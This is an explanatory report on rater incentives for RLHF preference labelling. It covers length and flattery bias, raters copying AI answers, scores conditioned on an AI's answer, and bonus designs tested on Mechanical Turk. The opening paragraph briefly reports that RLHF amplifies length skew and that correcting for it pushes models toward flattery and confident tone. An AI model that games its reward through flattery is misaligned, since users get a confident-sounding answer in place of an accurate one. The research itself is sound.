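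The effect of length on human labels can be small. In *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2%. The gap would have been much wider if many raters had always picked the longer response. But *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight length skew in the labels, and that length is a dominant influence on votes in large public comparisons of models. It also finds that correcting for length during training is most likely to shift the pressure onto flattery and confident tone.

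*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) looked for individual biased labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. The researchers used a statistical method to pick the 100 labels that seemed most affected by flattery. Four reviewers, two of them authors, judged 55 of these labels to be wrong, compared with 33 of 100 labels drawn at random. The preferred responses often contained excessive apologies or a personal tone, while the rejected ones were more factual.

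These figures show which cues already influence people. They don't come from experiments in which raters earned a bonus for matching one another, but such a bonus would give raters a further reason to follow those cues. The figures also don't show how many raters skim. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government site where the public compares AI models, warns that some users may vote on length, tone or formatting without reading both responses, but gives no rate.

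### How often paid workers use AI

Copying an AI's answer is more tempting than judging by length because the AI's answer is usually more accurate. Raters who ask the same model will also mostly get the same answer. In the best-known early measurement, Veselovsky and colleagues (2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model in a summarization task.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, found a much wider range when they ran the same five-minute survey on two platforms in summer 2025. They suspected 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 people on Mechanical Turk of using AI, although everyone had an approval rating above 98%. They flagged people who admitted using AI, copied survey text and pasted in outside text, or pasted text for every open question. Two in five Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses,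 so some may have been working together or may have been the same person.

Attempts to prevent AI use had mixed results. When Xu and Malkin asked a separate group of 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, they detected no use, but the 8% in the original group was only four people, so the difference could be chance. With copy and paste blocked on Mechanical Turk, 29% of participants gave irrelevant or one-word answers to open questions. Fast completion was not a sign of AI use, since suspected users took a median of ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else.

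Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed researchers who hire online workers. Of 100 who had collected written answers this way, 44 had noticed AI-generated ones. This figure doesn't measure how many workers used AI, and the most experienced researchers reported AI-generated answers more often. AI systems can also pass standard attention checks, so passing one is no longer good evidence that a person read the question.

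*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that several OpenAI contractors lost their jobs for using AI to do their training work, but these firings don't show how common the practice is among the company's thousands of contractors.

All these rates come from writing tasks and surveys, and copying is harder to detect in preference labels. A person who uses AI to write a paragraph usually pastes it into the form, and the paragraph may look machine-written. A rater who asks a chatbot which response is better only has to click A or B. The labelling software could record that the rater copied both responses, but not if the rater took a screenshot or used a second device. In that case, the remaining evidence is the pattern of the rater's choices.

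### Scoring agreement beyond the AI's answer

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, use that pattern to adapt the correlated-agreement score. The project first asks an AI model to judge the same pairs. It then sorts the pairs into groups by the AI's answer and calculates the score separately within each group, so that a rater's matches on one pair are compared only with matches on other pairs where the AI gave the same answer. If z is the AI's answer, the expected score for two possible labels is

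$$S=\sum_z P(z)\Big[P(\text{match on the same pair}\mid z)-P(\text{match on different pairs}\mid z)\Big]$$

Suppose A and B are each the better response half the time, and careful raters and the AI are each right on 80% of pairs, with independent errors. Before the grouping, two raters who copy the AI score 0.50 each, as Dev and Eli do against each other. Two careful raters score 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18 each.

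We can compute the score using only the pairs where the AI chose A. The copiers answer A on all of them, so their answers always match on the same pair and also across different pairs. Their score is therefore 1 − 1 = 0.

Response A is better on 80% of these pairs, so a careful rater chooses A on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. Two careful raters still match on 68% of shared pairs, because their errors are independent. On different pairs, they match 0.68² + 0.32² = 56.5% of the time. Their score is therefore 0.68 − 0.565 = 0.115, or about 0.12. The calculation is the same for pairs where the AI chose B.

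| Two raters | Score before grouping | Score after grouping |
|---|---|---|
| Both copy the project's AI | 0.50 | 0 |
| One copies it, one is careful | 0.18 | 0 |
| Both are careful | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Both copy a different AI with 80% accuracy and independent errors | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Both pick the longer response, right on 60% of pairs | 0.50 | 0.49 |

A careful rater earns more on average by reporting their own judgment than by contradicting the AI for its own sake. If the rater judges that B is better where the AI chose A, reporting B earns 0.18 on average, because a careful peer is then more likely than usual to say B too. If the rater agrees with the AI, saying so earns 0.08 on average. In either case, misreporting loses as much on average as the honest report would have earned.

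This does not contradict Theorems 1 and 2, because they apply to bonuses calculated from raters' reports alone, and here the project also has its own copy of the low-effort signal. The last two rows of the table show how much the result depends on having a copy of the right signal.

### Tests on simulated copiers

Zhang and colleagues tested the score on two datasets. In MultiPref, two ordinary raters and two experts labelled each pair. In the other, five Mechanical Turk workers judged whether each of 3,459 social media comments was hateful, offensive or toxic.

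Neither dataset identifies real cheaters, so the researchers made some up. They replaced up to 20% of the raters with copies of an AI model's answers. They replaced others with random labels, and others with raters who nearly always gave the most common answer. They then measured how often a randomly chosen original rater scored higher than a randomly chosen cheater. A figure of 0.5 means the method does no better than guessing, and 1 means it separates the two groups perfectly. These are the averages for MultiPref:

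| Model the cheaters copied | Output agreement | Correlated agreement | Dawid-Skene | Conditioned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Mistral (7 billion parameters) | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Gemma (2 billion) | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

The conditioned score was clearly better only when the cheaters copied GPT-4. When they copied any of the other four models, Dawid-Skene, which needs no AI answers, did as well or slightly better. This is probably because the weaker models' choices differed so much from people's that their copiers stood out as inaccurate raters. GPT-4's choices were much closer to people's, so the older methods often misclassified its copiers as good raters. In the worst tenth of the GPT-4 simulations, the figure was at most 0.41 for Dawid-Skene and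 at most 0.77 for the conditioned score.

Today's models are far stronger than any of these five, so the GPT-4 row is probably the best guide to what a project would face now. Even in that row, the test may understate how well the score works, because some of the original raters may also have been copying an AI.

The project doesn't need an AI answer for every pair. In nearly all the tests, AI answers for half the items were enough for the conditioned score to beat ordinary correlated agreement, and in the easiest cases a fifth was enough.

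### When the conditioned score fails

If raters copy a model other than the one the project used, the project removes only the agreement that the two models share. In the worked example, the models' errors are independent and the copiers keep a score of 0.44, nearly four times what careful raters get. Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating the score once for each model raters might use and keeping the lowest result. This still worked well in simulations where each copier picked one of two models and the project had answers from both.

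They add that copying is less concerning when each copier uses a different model, because the copiers then agree less with each other and look like outliers. But different models often make the same mistakes. In Kohli's study, nine AI judges supplied only about as much information as two independent ones.

Raters who copy a model can keep some of their score even when the pairs are grouped by that same model's answers, because a model may answer differently when asked the same question twice. On MultiPref, Zhang and colleagues compared two raters who each asked GPT-4 separately, grouping the pairs by a third GPT-4 answer. The copiers had an expected score of 0.256, compared with 0.225 for two human raters. This was the only combination of models and datasets they tested in which two copiers scored higher than two people.

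This exception matters more for paying raters than for detecting cheaters. When at most a fifth of raters copy, a copier's peer is usually someone who doesn't, and copiers score lower against such peers than other raters do. But if most raters copied GPT-4, they would earn more from this bonus than careful raters would, which would encourage them to keep copying.

Raters may also combine their own judgement with the AI's. The theory covers a rater who reads some pairs and copies the AI's answer on the rest. In the worked example, a rater who copies on half the pairs scores half as much as a fully careful one when the peer is careful. The theory guarantees much less when a rater blends their own judgement of a pair with the AI's answer to it. Zhang and colleagues prove that if copiers' answers share anything that the project's AI answers don't capture, blending can score higher than honest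 answers in some circumstances. Their data showed this kind of uncaptured agreement for every model.

They consider blending unrealistic because the rater has already done the work. But a rater who has read two close responses and still can't decide might well ask a chatbot to break the tie.

The score also works only if human judgement is the standard the project wants. If the AI is much more accurate than people, two raters who agree with each other but not with the AI will often both be wrong, and the bonus will reward their shared mistake.

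### Paying for what a quick look misses

Grouping by the AI's answer has almost no effect on raters who follow length, as the table shows. The project could also group the pairs by length, comparing matches only among pairs where the AI gave the same answer and the same response was longer. In the worked example, this cuts the score of raters who follow length to zero and only lowers the score of two careful raters from 0.115 to 0.112. But every new two-way cue doubles the number of groups. With five cues, a rater's 400 weekly pairs are spread over 32 groups of about a dozen each, too few for a reliable score.

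Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, propose the more general solution of paying raters for information beyond what a low-effort rater would have. They start with an example of how ordinary agreement bonuses can discourage experts from answering correctly. When asked which US state is closest to Africa, most people guess Florida, but the answer is Maine. An expert who expects to be paired with a guesser earns more by saying Florida.

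The expert, however, knows both the right answer and what most people will guess. Kong and Schoenebeck assume that anyone who has done the careful work also knows what a hasty person would say. In their scheme, raters give their own answer and can also report the answers that less effort would have produced. The project pays separately for the information from each level of effort, counting only what it adds to the levels below.

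Their main example is an essay that a grader can judge on length, writing style or quality. Judging quality takes the most effort, and good essays are usually well written. A hasty grader, who judges only length and style, has 0.919 units of information in common with a careful peer, compared with 0.930 for a careful grader, who also judges quality. A bonus based on total shared information would therefore pay the hasty grader almost 99% as much. If the bonus counts only what the peer's quality judgement adds to length and style, the careful grader has 0.0115 units in common with it and the hasty one 0.0041, a ratio of 2.8 to 1.

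The project can then spend most of the money on information about quality. In the example, it pays about 424 for each unit of this information and 0.56 for each unit of information about style. These weights just cover the effort of the two most efficient graders. But because the quality weight is so large and multiplies such a small quantity, chance differences in the score become large differences in pay unless each grader judges a great many essays.

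A preference project could use a simpler version with two levels. Kong and Schoenebeck suggest giving some people only 15 seconds per item and paying the others for agreement beyond what the 15-second answers predict. The quick raters would follow the most obvious cues, including ones nobody at the company had thought of. The project would also have to pay for the quick labels and keep the careful raters from seeing them.

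The method remains theoretical. Kong and Schoenebeck acknowledge that its central assumption can fail if raters collude on something irrelevant, such as the third letter of the third word, because a careful rater wouldn't know to report it. Their proofs also require enough raters working at the highest level of effort to compare with one another, so the method wouldn't help a project in which everyone already skims.

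### The cost to honest raters who agree with an AI

A careful rater can agree with an AI because both are right. Grouping by the AI's answer removes this agreement along with the copying, so honest raters earn less as the AI improves, even if their own work stays the same. For two careful raters who are each 80% accurate:

| Accuracy of the project's AI | Careful raters' score | Value of a point that covers $2 of care |
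|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.18 | $11 |
| 80% | 0.115 | $17 |
| 90% | 0.065 | $31 |
| 95% | 0.034 | $58 |
| 99% | 0.007 | $281 |

On clear pairs, where a strong model is nearly always right, the bonus would cost far more than the labels are worth, and the project has little reason to buy human labels for them anyway. The score is more useful on pairs where people and AI models often differ. But many of those pairs are matters of taste, and a careful rater who shares the AI's taste will score close to zero, as if they had copied its answers.

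The scores are also too imprecise to justify accusing anyone. Suppose 10 of 100 raters copy an AI, and the conditioned score ranks an honest rater above a copier 85% of the time, as in the GPT-4 simulations. If both groups' scores follow normal curves with the same spread, a cut-off that flags 5% of honest raters flags about 43% of copiers, which comes to four or five honest raters and about four copiers.

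Researchers already act on weaker evidence than this. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 39% of those who had noticed AI-generated answers had rejected workers' submissions and 39% had blocked workers, most often because of writing style or unusual speed. A preference project can instead ask a flagged rater to judge a few new pairs on a video call and explain each choice. An honest rater who agrees with the AI should be able to point to the passages that led to each choice, and the project can then leave that rater's pay unchanged.

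## Turning a quality score into pay

A project can score raters on gold questions, expert checks or agreement with other raters. The score gives them a reason to be careful only if something they value depends on it, usually money. If B is the bonus, careful work is worthwhile when

$$B\times\big[P(\text{bonus}\mid\text{care})-P(\text{bonus}\mid\text{skimming})\big]\;\ge\;\text{cost of care}$$

A bonus motivates careful work only to the extent that care raises the chance of earning it, because a rater who skims will sometimes earn it too. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) uses the same condition for two reviewers who compete for a prize. Under flat pay, careful work earns nothing extra, so in that model a reviewer works hard only if the extra effort is no burden to them.

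### A worked example

Suppose a rater can skim a pair in three minutes or judge it carefully in six, and values time at $20 an hour. Care then costs $1 a pair. The project checks 5% of pairs and pays a bonus for each right answer on a checked pair. Care raises the chance of a right answer from 50% to 97%, so the bonus must be at least

$$B=\frac{1}{0.05\times(0.97-0.50)}\approx 42.6$$

or about $43. A careful rater earns an average of $2.06 in bonuses per pair, which is twice what the care costs. A rater who guesses earns $1.06, because half the guesses are right. Checking 10% of pairs would halve the bonus to about $21 but leave these averages unchanged.

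Less informative checks need larger bonuses. If care raises an annotator's rate of agreement with an expert only from 50% to 73%, the bonus must be about $87. Stiennon and colleagues' researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

This calculation assumes that each rater gets a fixed number of pairs. If raters can take any number, a skimmer completes 20 pairs an hour, of which one is checked on average, and gets 0.5 checked answers right. A careful rater completes ten and gets 0.485 right. The skimmer therefore earns more in bonuses, however large the bonus is, and twice as much base pay if the project pays by the pair. A project should cap the number of pairs or pay the base by the hour. Hourly pay removes the gain from finishing early, although a rater can still skim and leave the page open.

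### Base pay, pooled scores and the value of the job

When the number of pairs is fixed, base pay doesn't affect the bonus condition, because the rater receives it either way, but it does raise the total bill. The bonuses average $2.06 a pair, slightly more than the $2 that six minutes of work is worth at $20 an hour. Adding a base of $1 a pair raises the total to $3.06. A project could drop the base and still pay a careful rater enough on average, but a few faulty gold questions could then cost that rater a large part of the week's income.

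Pooling the checks into one weekly bonus costs less. If 5% of a rater's 400 weekly pairs are gold questions, there are 20 to score. Suppose the project pays the bonus to anyone who gets at least 17 right. A careful rater passes 99.7% of the time and a guesser about 0.1% of the time. A week of careful work costs the rater $400 in time, so a bonus of $402 is enough to make careful work pay better than guessing all week. Creating the same incentive by paying for each right answer would cost an average of $826.

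Raters may also work carefully to keep the job. If failing a test means removal, the value of the remaining work adds to the incentive from the bonus. Suppose each week of a six-week contract is worth $160 more to the rater than the next best use of the time. A rater who fails in week one loses $800 over the remaining five weeks, so no bonus is needed. A rater who fails in week four loses only $320, so the project needs to add a bonus of $82. In the last week there is no later work to lose, so the bonus has to be the full $402. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* adds a whitelist of approved reviewers to its model and treats the value of staying on it as fixed. That assumption suits open-ended work better than a short contract.

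### Why heavy fines are not an option

In theory, a company could save almost all the cost of checking labels if it checked very few and fined raters heavily for the wrong ones. If it checked one pair in 10,000, a fine of about $21,300 for each wrong answer it found would satisfy the bonus condition. A careful rater would lose an average of only six cents a pair.

Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2023), in *Monitoring with Rich Data*, discuss an extreme version of this idea due to the economist James Mirrlees. Even with very imprecise monitoring, an employer can sometimes get close to the ideal outcome by imposing an enormous penalty for results that almost never occur when people work properly. But over a six-week contract of 2,400 pairs, about one careful rater in 140 would still owe $21,300 for an honest mistake.

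Few annotators would accept a contract that fines them heavily for wrong answers on rare checks, and few could pay the fine. *Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) notes that harsh punishment can make rare checks effective, but that pay can't be negative in most real applications. Under this constraint, called limited liability, the project has to reward right answers instead of fining wrong ones, which means paying for lucky guesses.

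The extra cost can be large when scores respond only slightly to effort. Zhang and Schoenebeck (2023), in *High-Effort Crowds*, give an example in which full effort costs a worker $10 and earns an average score of 10, while 90% effort costs $9 and earns 9.9. The last tenth of a point must be worth $1, so each point must be worth $10. A requester could pay $10 for each point above nine, which gives a fully committed worker $10, but a worker who scored zero would owe $90. If pay can't fall below zero and has to be linear, the requester must pay for all ten points, or $100. (The paper subtracts 9.9 points instead of nine, which would pay the worker only $1.)

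### Linear pay, cut-offs and thresholds

Under linear pay, every right answer earns the same amount. Threshold pay gives a fixed bonus to anyone who reaches a pass mark. A project can also combine the two by paying nothing up to a cut-off and a fixed amount for each right answer above it. *Broad Validity of the First-Order Approach in Moral Hazard* (2025) discusses conditions under which this combined form is optimal.

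Each rule below makes a week of careful work at least as attractive as a week of guessing to a rater who cares only about average earnings. The week has 400 pairs and 20 checks.

| Weekly bonus | Careful rater's average | Guesser's average |
|---|---|---|
| $42.60 for each right answer | $826 | $426 |
| $47 for each right answer after the tenth | $441 | $41 |
| $402 for at least 17 right answers | $401 | $1 |

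The cut-off removes most of the payment for lucky guesses, but each further right answer still earns money. The threshold is slightly cheaper, but it gives raters less reason to judge every pair carefully. Under the threshold, a rater who judges 91% of the pairs carefully and guesses the rest still passes 95% of the time. They save $36 worth of time and lose only about $19 in expected bonus.

### Why raters ease off as the test gets sharper

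More checks may not solve this problem, because a more accurate test also makes it safer to work just above the pass mark. The table keeps the bonus at $402 and the pass mark at 85%, and shows the share of pairs a rater would judge carefully if they wanted to earn the most after the cost of effort.

| Checks | Pass mark | Most profitable commitment rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17 | 91% | 95% |
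| 100 | 85 | 86% | 98% |
| 400 | 340 | 82% | 99% |
| Unlimited | 85% | Falls towards 74% | Rises towards 100% |

A rater needs a smaller safety margin against bad luck with 400 checks than with 20, so the rater can skim more. The company can restore effort by raising the pass mark, but then more raters who are doing what the company wants will fail by chance, because their scores are closer to the mark.

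Liu, Wang and colleagues work out what this costs. They compare a company's payoff with the ideal one it would get if it could observe care directly. As the number of checks n grows, the shortfall from the ideal shrinks at these rates:

$$\text{threshold pay: }\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\log n}}\qquad\qquad\text{linear pay: }\frac{1}{n}$$

Increasing the number of checks from 100 to 400 divides the shortfall by about 2.3 under threshold pay and by four under linear pay. Provably, no form of payment can make the shortfall shrink faster than 1/n, where n is the number of checks.

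The shortfall comes from risk. A risk-averse rater values an uncertain payment averaging $400 less than a certain $400, so the company must pay extra. Under linear pay, the variance of the payment falls as 1/n, as it does for any average. Under threshold pay, the variance depends on how often the rater fails. Because raters adjust their effort as checks are added, the gap between their expected score and the pass mark shrinks roughly as √(log n/n), and the chance of failing falls only as 1/√(n log n). It would fall exponentially if their effort stayed fixed.

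More informative checks reduce the shortfall too. For linear pay it is proportional to 1/(nI), where I measures how much one check reveals about the commitment rate η. If a check succeeds with probability (1 + cη)/2, then

$$I=\frac{c^2}{1-c^2\eta^2}$$

At η = 0.8, gold questions with c = 0.94 give I ≈ 2.03, while expert checks with c = 0.46 give I ≈ 0.24. A project would need about eight times as many expert checks as gold questions to get equally close to the ideal.

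These are rates of improvement, so they don't show which form is cheaper with 20 checks. They also rest on the assumptions that raters are risk-averse, can choose any commitment rate between 0 and 1, and find each further increase in care at least as hard as the last. The company must also know raters' preferences well enough to predict how they will respond to a contract, and be able to vary pay widely enough to offset the burden of any level of effort, which limited liability may prevent.

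The result depends on raters being risk-averse. If they care only about average pay, linear pay can achieve the ideal outcome with a single check, provided the base payment can be set as low as necessary. Simulations by Liu, Wang and colleagues support ranking linear pay above threshold pay for risk-averse raters, but the simulations involved no real people.

### When effort comes in steps

Frick and colleagues reach the opposite ranking because they assume that workers choose from a fixed list of effort levels. Suppose a rater can only judge every pair carefully or guess on all of them. A company with many checks can set a pass mark just above a guesser's usual score, so that guessers nearly always fail and careful raters almost never do. No rater can do just enough work to pass, because there is no effort level between guessing and judging carefully. As the number of checks, n, grows, the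 shortfall then shrinks exponentially under threshold pay, but only as 1/n under linear pay.

Threshold pay can cost less than linear pay even with few checks. In one of their examples, the ideal payment is 16.1 units. With 20 measurements of the worker's effort, linear pay costs about 0.65 units more than that, while pay based on the best threshold costs at most 0.004 units more, by their formula.

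They left continuous effort as an open problem, and Liu, Wang and colleagues gave an answer. Preference labelling usually looks more like the continuous case, since a rater can skim one pair in ten or one in two. The stepwise model may fit better when raters choose between doing the work and running a script that clicks at random. A lenient threshold would be a cheap way to deter the script, but it wouldn't stop an otherwise careful rater from skimming the longest pairs.

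### Tournaments

In a tournament, the project ranks raters by score and pays fixed prizes for the top places, so it knows the total cost in advance. Ranking can also protect raters from shared bad luck. If one week's gold questions are unusually hard, everyone's score falls but the order may stay the same. Zhang and Schoenebeck cite a 1983 result by Green and Stokey that tournaments work better than individual contracts when such shared shocks are large enough, and worse when there are none.

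Xu and colleagues work through a contest between two raters. Each rater's effort e costs e², and their score is e plus random noise, with a variance of 1 from the quality of the work and σ² from the checks. To make both raters choose effort e, the winner's prize must be

$$4e\sqrt{\pi(1+\sigma^2)}$$

as long as this also covers both raters' effort. For e = 1, the prize is 7.1 if the checks add no noise and 14.2 if they add a variance of 3. The two raters' effort costs only 2 in total, so an inaccurate ranking is expensive.

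Zhang and Schoenebeck find that a single prize is the cheapest way to motivate effort in larger groups of equally able raters who don't mind risk, if the prize is large enough to make taking part worthwhile. Often it is too small. In their example, an $80 prize leads ten raters to put in $10 of effort each, so each loses an average of $2 and would rather leave. Raising the prize would change how hard they work, so the solution is to pay equal prizes to a larger share of the group.

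Zhang and Schoenebeck compared tournaments with linear pay in simulations with 52 raters, each labelling 100 of 1,000 tasks. Tournaments cost much less at almost every target level of effort. Liu, Wang and colleagues prefer linear pay, but the two findings are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. Zhang and Schoenebeck's simulated raters don't mind risk, and limited liability makes linear pay expensive. Liu, Wang and colleagues assume that raters dislike risk and that pay can go low enough to avoid rewarding guesses. In a real project, raters dislike risk and there is a limit to how low pay can go. Paying for each right answer above a cut-off is a sensible compromise, since it reduces the reward for guessing without making the whole bonus depend on one answer.

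Unequal ability is another problem for tournaments. *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance* (2024) presents a model in which both contestants try less as the gap in ability grows, because the weaker one has little chance of winning and the stronger one can win without much effort. In the paper's data on darts players, the stronger players don't behave as the model predicts. Even so, ranking novices and experts together in a preference project would give the novices little reason to try. Raters who compete for prizes also have less reason to help one another understand the guidelines.

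### Keeping honesty worthwhile

On gold questions, a rater can't raise the chance of passing by giving an answer they believe is wrong. When scores are based on other raters' labels, most peer-prediction schemes guarantee only that honesty gives the highest average score if the others are honest. If pay is linear in the score, honesty then also earns the most on average. But if pay depends on passing a threshold or winning a tournament, a rater may earn more by answering dishonestly in a way that lowers their average score but makes an extreme score more likely.

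In the earlier safety example, the peer truth serum gives an honest rater a higher average score per item than a rater who always answers "harmful", the rare answer that scores highest for a match. But if the project scores a single item and pays a bonus only for that top score, the rater who always answers "harmful" has a 10% chance of the bonus. The honest rater has a 4% chance, because they find 10% of items harmful and a peer agrees on 40% of those.

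To discourage dishonesty in winner-take-all tournaments, Zhang and Schoenebeck add the same amount of random noise to everyone's score. With enough noise, a rater gains little by making their own score more variable, so dishonesty is unprofitable because it lowers their average score. But the noise also makes the ranking less responsive to effort, so the prize has to be larger.

*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* aims for a stronger guarantee. If S is a rater's score, then for every possible pass mark t and every other way of reporting,

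$$P(S_{\text{honest}}\ge t)\;\ge\;P(S_{\text{other}}\ge t)$$

when the other raters are honest. An honest rater then has at least as good a chance of reaching any pass mark, so honesty remains optimal under any payment that rises with the score.

One way to turn a quality score into pay is to use a lottery. If scores run from −1 to 1, a rater who scores 0.18 receives one point with probability 0.59 and nothing otherwise. Honest labeling maximizes the average score, so it also maximizes the chance of receiving the point. However, a single lottery discards much of the information in the labels. When the score is simple agreement over 100 pairs, the lottery's payout is ten times less sensitive to effort, relative to its random variation, than the score itself. Splitting the pairs into blocks and running a lottery for each recovers some of that sensitivity.

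Another method, enforced agreement, fixes in advance how many times each answer appears in a rater's scored labels. Suppose the target is 50 A's and 50 B's, and a rater reports 56 A's. The scoring program changes six randomly chosen A's to B's, then counts matches with a peer. A rater gains nothing by overusing the common answer, because the program changes the surplus. This is guaranteed with two possible answers but not always with three, so adding a tie button can break the guarantee.

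Many preference projects won't need either method. Simple agreement has the stronger property when raters expect a peer's most likely answer to match their own. That expectation is reasonable for clear pairs but not for matters of taste. None of these methods protects against shortcuts that raters share, because the guarantee assumes that peers report honestly.

The paper also simulated 50 raters who each labelled 50 of 500 tasks. Threshold bonuses based on these scores could cost less than the best linear payments under limited liability, especially when the target effort was high. But the simulation set the pass mark at the 75th percentile of scores, so three quarters of raters would miss the bonus even if they all worked equally hard.

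### How often careful raters fail

Before announcing a pass mark, a project should calculate how many careful raters will fail it. The table covers a weekly test of 20 gold questions. It compares careful raters who get 97% of the questions right with equally careful raters who get 90% right because the questions are harder or the answer key has errors.

| Pass mark | 97% accurate: fails a given week | 97% accurate: fails at least once in six weeks | 90% accurate: fails a given week | 90% accurate: fails at least once in six weeks |
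|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 of 20 | 0.3% | 2% | 13% | 58% |
| 18 of 20 | 2% | 12% | 32% | 90% |
| 19 of 20 | 12% | 54% | 61% | Over 99% |
| 20 of 20 | 46% | 97% | 88% | Over 99% |

If the pass mark is strict, the careful raters who miss the bonus can outnumber the careless ones. Suppose 90 of 100 raters are fully careful and 97% accurate, and the other ten guess on half their pairs. With a pass mark of 19, about 11 careful raters and ten careless ones fail each week. Lowering the mark to 17 still fails eight careless raters and usually no careful ones.

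False failures also weaken the incentive, because care then raises the chance of a bonus by less. When the mark goes up from 17 to 19, the bonus needed to make careful work a better choice than guessing rises from $402 to about $454.

Frick and colleagues argue for lenient pass marks on similar grounds. In their main model, once the company has plenty of data, its main concern is failing workers who did make an effort. They cite a survey of firms that pay bonuses, in which the most common practice was to pay them to at least three quarters of the workers. Their conclusion changes when limited liability is severe enough that even someone who makes no effort would want the job. The company then also has to worry about paying guessers, so the best pass mark balances the two kinds of error.

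### Notice, appeals and unpaid work

A bonus can't influence raters who don't know how to earn it. Before work starts, a project should tell them the amount, the pass mark, roughly how many items it checks and what happens if they fail, though it can keep the check questions secret. Announcing the pass mark helps raters aim just above it, but hiding it would leave them guessing how careful the project wants them to be. Paying for each right answer above a cut-off avoids much of the incentive to aim just above the mark, because further effort can still raise a rater's pay.

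Appeals let careful raters challenge a faulty answer key. The project can show a rater the questions they missed, ask for their reasons and have an expert who didn't write the key review them. With 50 careful raters at 97% accuracy and a pass mark of 18, about one fails each week, usually with three wrong answers. At six minutes per answer, an expert can review those three in less than 20 minutes. The project should then retire the questions it has revealed.

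Refusing to pay for rejected work puts much more of a rater's pay at risk than withholding a bonus. A 40-hour week at $20 an hour pays $800. If the project pays nothing when a rater scores below 19 out of 20, a careful rater who is 97% accurate loses 12% of their pay on average. To bring the average back to $800, the project would have to pay about $909 for each accepted week. And if it still uses the rejected labels, it saves money each time it fails a rater.

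Liu, Cai and colleagues quote a Reddit user who reported earning nearly $2,000 on the labelling platform Outlier and complained about people who cheat, then protest when they are removed without pay. Some of those people may have cheated, but a careful rater who failed by bad luck would protest too. A project can avoid the worst of these cases by paying the agreed base for all completed work and letting the quality score affect only the bonus and future assignments. If it suspects fraud, it can pause new work while someone reviews the evidence.

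## What experiments on paid online work found about bonuses

The pay calculations so far assume that raters weigh money against effort and understand the odds of earning a bonus. Since 2009, researchers have tested such assumptions by randomly assigning people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to different payments for the same task. Most of these experiments used tasks with known answers, such as finding typos, so the researchers could measure quality directly.

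### Higher pay and small bonuses

In 2009, Mason and Watts paid people a fixed amount for each task and let them do as many as they liked. Higher pay led people to complete more tasks but didn't improve the quality of their work. Yin, Chen and Sun (2013), in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, find this unsurprising, because if every acceptable answer earns the same amount, a worker does best by giving a barely acceptable one and moving on. A preference project that pays by the pair and never checks the labels gives its raters the same reason to do barely acceptable work.

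Mason and Watts also asked workers what the task should have paid. Workers generally named more than they had received, and those who were paid more named higher amounts, so the better-paid workers didn't feel they owed better work.

In 2011, Shaw, Horton and Chen compared fourteen financial, social and mixed incentive schemes. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) classify four of these as performance pay. The four schemes framed the money as either a reward for good answers or a penalty for bad ones, and judged answers either objectively or by agreement with other workers. Of the four, only the penalty for disagreeing with other workers made a statistically significant difference. The amount at stake was 3 cents on top of a base of 30 cents.

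According to Harvard's summary of *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, workers were most accurate when their pay depended on anticipating other people's answers. This is mildly encouraging for peer-consistency bonuses, since the researchers measured accuracy as well as agreement. But anticipating other people's answers leads workers to the right one only when most people are likely to find it.

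### A bonus for finding typos

Ho and colleagues inserted 20 spelling mistakes into an article and asked 1,000 people to proofread it for 50 cents each. About a third of the workers could earn another $1 by finding at least 75% of the typos that other workers found. Another third received the extra $1 however they performed, and the rest heard nothing about a bonus.

Workers who could earn the bonus found 1.3 more typos on average than those without one (p = 0.042). That is 6.5% of the typos in the article. But workers who received the extra dollar unconditionally also found 1.3 more (p = 0.036), which seems to contradict Mason and Watts.

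Another part of the experiment helps to explain this. The researchers told half the workers in each group that finding a single typo would guarantee their base pay. With this guarantee, workers with no bonus found 1.5 fewer typos on average, and those with the unconditional dollar found 1.3 fewer. Clients on Mechanical Turk can reject work, in which case the worker isn't paid and their approval rating falls. Ho and colleagues conclude that workers treat even flat pay as if it depended on quality, because they fear rejection. A higher flat payment then means they lose more if their work is rejected.

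The guarantee made no significant difference to workers who could earn the conditional bonus. Paying the agreed base for all completed work in a preference project protects careful raters from an unlucky test result, but under flat pay it may also reduce effort. A bonus that depends on quality seems to make up for most of that loss.

The conditional bonus was also cheaper. Workers who could earn it received 97 cents on average, so about 47% of them must have reached the target. The researchers paid about 36 cents for each additional typo found, compared with 77 cents when they gave everyone the extra dollar.

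### Pass marks and the size of the bonus

Ho and colleagues then varied the target for the $1 bonus with 585 new workers. When the target was 75% of the typos found by others, workers found an average of 1.2 more typos than with no bonus (p = 0.049). A 25% target raised the average by 1.1, but the evidence was weaker (p = 0.082). A 100% target produced no significant improvement, perhaps because some workers thought it was out of reach and gave up.

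Another group could earn the dollar by finding five typos. The article contained 20, so this was almost the same target as 25%, but workers didn't know the total. Workers with the target of five found 1.9 fewer typos than the 25% group and about 0.8 fewer than workers with no bonus. They didn't stop reading earlier, so they may have read less closely. People can infer how little work is enough from a low target given as a fixed number, which is another reason to pay for each right answer above a cut-off.

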